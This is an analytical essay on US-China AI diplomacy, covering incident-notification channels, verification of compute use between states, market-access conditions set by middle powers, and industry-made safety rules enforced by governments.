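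Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need their own companies to tell them about serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. California gives large developers up to 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If a company took that long and then used all 15 days, a foreign government could wait more than three weeks for an explanation.

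Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

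None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent says American labs need to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models.

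Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that relations currently allow. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the gap helps, because Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but he still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

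### What each state can observe

Satellites can show each government the other country's large data centers, but not whether anyone is training a new model there. A government that detected a training run might also have less time to respond than one that noticed a rival building a battleship, because battleships took years to build and a training run may finish in a few months.

The United States can examine Chinese models unusually closely because several leading Chinese companies publish their weights, but it can't tell from the weights what a company is training next. American companies keep their best models closed and generally don't offer them in China, so the Chinese government can test them only indirectly. It can learn a good deal about American spending on data centers, since listed companies have to report their investments to shareholders.

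The United States learns from export licenses how many advanced chips Chinese companies buy legally, although the record leaves out smuggled chips. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it may buy because it is trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will lose one of its better sources of information on how much computing power China has.

Spies probably detect some breaches that other monitoring misses. But a government that learns of a breach from a secret source may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing the source, and so struggle to convince other countries or its own companies that the breach happened. A state that wanted to keep the agreement going might also ignore weak evidence.

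Serious limits on AI would therefore need inspections or equipment that records how large groups of chips are being used. Either would reveal some commercial and military secrets. Checking only the amount of computing power at declared sites would protect more secrets but miss improvements in training methods and any undeclared sites. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* implies that inspectors would also have to work faster as AI progress accelerated.

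### Conditions set by middle powers

Countries without a leading AI company could still influence those that have one. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union admit AI products to their markets only if the developers meet common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. The countries could share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

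These countries and the whole European Union together produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output, about as much as the United States. A developer might give up sales in South Africa to avoid an audit, but it would be much less willing to give up all of these markets. A single test that all of them accepted would also cost developers less than a different one in each country.

Trade conditions have helped other treaties. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. But meeting the treaty's obligations also cost little compared with the benefits. FAO reports an American estimate that the United States would gain about $1,373 billion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if it alone carried out its obligations. A country that blocked the most capable AI models could lose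 far more relative to what it could be sure of gaining.

Each middle power would be tempted to leave such an agreement, because a country that admitted an untested model the others refused could attract companies that wanted to use it. The European Union has an advantage because its members already share a market and a law on AI. The other countries would need to join without a common court to enforce the rules.

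Market access also gives the middle powers little control over models that developers use only internally. They could require developers to accept audits of internal use before selling anything in their markets, but they would have to trust inspectors in the United States or China. They would also have trouble excluding open-weight models.

### Could states back rules made by companies?

American and Chinese developers might agree on technical rules more easily than their governments could. Their engineers already use similar tests, and companies from both countries signed the Seoul commitments. The developers could agree on one test for dangerous hacking ability, for example, and on what a developer must do when a model fails it. Each government would then enforce the rule on its own companies, and the two governments would exchange the results.

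American and Chinese companies would need their governments' cooperation even to start talks. US law could treat the talks as an illegal agreement between competitors, and export controls could make it risky for American engineers to explain to Chinese engineers how a test works. Chinese companies are also unlikely to discuss their best models with American rivals without Beijing's approval. Either government might also suspect that the other country's companies were negotiating on behalf of their state.

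China could probably enforce such a rule sooner than the United States. It already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before release, though these checks have focused heavily on political content. The US government relies mainly on voluntary promises such as the White House Accord. Washington could make a limited rule compulsory without joining the kind of global regulation that Trump rejects, but Chinese leaders would want assurance that the next administration would keep it.

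*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* also warns that when governments take over from the people who made the rules, a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines what makes cooperation work locally. In AI, companies may stop reporting accidents candidly if their government passes every detail to a rival state. The two governments could instead exchange a short notice of what happened, which systems it affected and whether it was still going on. That would be enough to tell an accident from an attack while revealing little about how to build the model.
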